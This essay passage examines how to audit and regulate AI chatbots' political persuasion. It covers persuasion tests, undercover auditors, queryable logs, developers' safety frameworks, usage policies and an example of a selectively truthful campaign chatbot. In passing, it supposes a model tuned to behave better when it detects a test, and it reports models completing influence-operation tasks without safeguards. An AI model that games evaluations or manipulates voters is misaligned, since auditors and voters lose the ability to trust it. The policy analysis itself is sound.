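### What could replace an advertisement library

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public library of the advertisements they show, including each one's sponsor and main targeting criteria. Opponents and journalists can therefore see what people were shown and respond to it. A chatbot that talks to 40,000 voters, however, produces 40,000 different conversations, and publishing them would expose what those voters said in private.

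A campaign could instead publish the chatbot's instructions, as xAI does with Grok's. This costs almost nothing, although it reveals the campaign's strategy to its rivals. Instructions can reveal a lot, since a single instruction in the sponsored-book experiment more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. But they don't reveal what a model learned in training, and someone would have to check that the chatbot was using the published version.

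Regulators could also require standard persuasion tests. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a possible design. It works like the persuasion experiments but compares material without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer people, and a model told to steer them. Researchers also record what people do afterwards. The tests measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, because a model that manipulates badly needs a different remedy from one that does it well but rarely tries.

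Each of these tests is affordable, but the total cost grows with the number of policy questions and model versions. Suppose a regulator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new version of a chatbot moves opinions by three points more than the last one. If opinions vary by a standard deviation of 25 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, the regulator needs about 1,100 people per version, or 2,200 in total. Chen and colleagues estimated that recruiting people through Prolific costs $2.39 per person, so testing one policy question would cost about $5,300. Ten questions would cost about $53,000, and the regulator would have to pay again whenever the company changed the model. A company could also make its model behave better when the model detected a test.

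Auditors posing as ordinary users would be harder to recognise. In the field experiment on stealth persuasion, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. An auditor who held 20 similar conversations would have about a 50 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, and with 100 the chance would be 97 per cent. But if a company put a political message into only one conversation in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the company targeted people by what they had told its chatbot over several years, auditors posing as invented users might never see the message.

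Researchers with access to a company's data could study real users. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request data from the largest platforms and search engines, but this right is less suited to private AI assistants. Access is also slow. The study that removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram feeds had Meta's cooperation, yet its results appeared more than five years after the election it covered.

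The most informative and riskiest option is for companies to keep conversation logs that outsiders can query but not read. A regulator might ask how often an assistant brought up a ballot measure when the user hadn't, and receive only a total. Such queries could reveal rare or targeted persuasion. But someone has to store the conversations, which thieves, police or litigants may want. In late 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it. Short storage periods and a ban on reporting small groups would reduce the risk, but they would also hide persuasion aimed at a few people.

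Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call for technical provenance records, which would help people trace AI-supplied information to its sources. These records would make it easier to catch false claims, but not true ones that a chatbot had selected to mislead. Badouard reports that regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe are recruiting data analysis specialists to develop new ways to audit chatbots. Regulators will probably need several methods, since a company can evade any one of them.

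### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's December 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear weapons, and models acting autonomously. The highest risk level for persuasion applied to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

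OpenAI published results under this framework that rated several models as a "medium" risk for persuasion. In early 2025, it placed their arguments at about the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies on r/ChangeMyView. It removed the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. It leaves persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

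In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejects this reasoning and argues that a need for a wider social response doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part. The experiments show that persuasion is measurable. Whether it is "net new" is disputed for much the same reasons as whether AI persuasion differs in kind. The last criterion is harder to judge because most of the effect on opinions fades within months, but a referendum result may be impossible to undo.

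Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. It told Axios that it had developed a new set of tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. The framework describes this threshold as exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

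The same version introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. A model could therefore become much more persuasive than any canvasser without reaching a threshold, as long as the company didn't expect severe harm. In its late 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI now has the same division, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as a systemic risk. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* dates that framework to 28 May 2026.

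The reason is probably the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. Companies can follow the code as one way to comply with the AI Act, and it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, defines this risk as strategically distorting the "behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers. So the code can cover changes in belief that Article 5 probably doesn't cover.

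OpenAI's definition mentions behaviour but not beliefs, although its examples include manipulating public opinion. The document has numbered risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm depends on who uses the model and how far the messages spread. It is less convincing for persuasiveness itself, which researchers can measure before release for a few thousand dollars.

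### Usage policies and published tests

Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaign messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use its services to run a public campaign chatbot, choose which voters receive which message, or write messages for different groups of voters, even if a person checks them first. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to summarise research or draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company was also refusing political advertisements during the midterms.

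Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned the promotion of any candidate, party, issue or position. In 2025 the company replaced this with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters or campaigns. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* explains that the old rule had interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's rules now depend more on deception and targeting, while OpenAI restricts honest campaigning because of its scale.

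Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports several tests of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment of political views | 95% | 96% |
| Right response to 600 election requests, half of them harmful | 100% | 99.8% |
| Right response in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |

The simulated influence operations involved several steps, like real ones. If a 6 per cent failure rate applied independently to each attempt, someone who tried ten times would have about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and Anthropic adds monitoring after release. The company also tested whether models could run an influence operation without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place, but Opus 4.7 and a model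 called Mythos Preview completed more than half without them.

These tests measure whether a model follows the rules, not how persuasive it is. A model could pass every test in the table and still be very persuasive in a conversation that the rules allow. Anthropic measured persuasiveness in 2024 and found that Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones.

An AI developer's policies bind only its own customers. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group planned to try again with an open-source model.

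### A campaign chatbot that tells only true things

Suppose the campaign for the tram puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot starts by saying that it is an AI, that the campaign pays for it and that it will argue for a yes vote. Everything it tells people is true. But it is instructed to talk about journey times and never to bring up, unless asked, the official estimate that the property tax could double if building runs late. If a voter asks directly about the tax, it gives a short, accurate answer and returns to journey times.

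This would almost certainly be legal in the EU. A regulator might see the selection of facts as deceptive, but the chatbot states its aim and answers questions truthfully, and significant harm would be hard to show. The opening notice satisfies Article 50 and meets much of the labelling requirement in the political advertising regulation. The campaign would also have to publish details of its funding and get explicit consent before using personal data to target anyone. From December 2027 the system will probably count as high-risk, which would require more testing and record-keeping but would not oblige it to present both sides.

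American law would be at least as permissive. The FTC doesn't police arguments about ballot measures, the bot doesn't hide its identity, and the FCC's ruling would apply only if the bot made calls. OpenAI would prohibit even an honest version of the bot, because it is a public campaign chatbot. Anthropic's rules are narrower and more likely to allow it, provided that it doesn't deceive or target voters. The campaign could also avoid both companies' rules by downloading a model.

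It seems odd that consumer law can forbid omissions that are legal in a political campaign. If the tram company's chatbot sold the voter a season ticket without mentioning a large fee, the omission could be illegal, yet the campaign's chatbot can legally leave out a tax that would cost her far more. One justification is that a ticket seller usually knows what a buyer needs to be told, whereas a campaign and its opponents disagree about which facts matter. Voters are also supposed to hear from a campaign's opponents, whose job is to answer it, and shops rarely have such opponents.

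That justification works less well when opponents can't see what the chatbot tells voters, as they could with a leaflet. The campaign could restore much of the protection that opponents' replies provide by publishing the chatbot's instructions and letting anyone, including rivals, question the version that voters use. This would cost little and wouldn't expose anyone's conversations, but the campaign would have to turn off personalisation or disclose how it worked.

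### Officials as judges of political speech

Many people would object to giving officials any power over such a chatbot. Whoever judged it misleading would have to decide how much attention the tax deserved, which is part of what the vote is about. The city council may have proposed the tram itself, and if it could penalise "manipulative" arguments, it might apply that label much more often to its opponents than to its supporters. Even a fair regulator could make small groups too nervous to argue.

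Most useful rules don't require anyone to judge a campaign's argument. An official can check whether a campaign named itself, stated its aim, got consent to use personal data and kept the records it promised, without taking a side on trams. The same duties can apply to both sides, and courts can review the penalties. A regulator can also test persuasion even-handedly by running the same test on both campaigns' chatbots and publishing both results. Leaving everything to AI companies wouldn't keep judgement out of politics either. OpenAI already decides which campaign tools people may build with its models, and a residents' association that disagrees has no vote on who makes those decisions.

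This reply is much stronger for disclosure and record-keeping than for a ban on manipulation. Philosophers haven't agreed on what manipulation is, so a broad ban would give the officials who apply it a lot of discretion. Article 5 reduces that danger by requiring significant harm, but as a result it doesn't cover most political persuasion. Neutral duties also cost a volunteer group more, relative to its budget, than a national party, so lawmakers should exempt small campaigns from the expensive ones. Almost anyone could afford to provide a short notice and keep a copy of the instructions.
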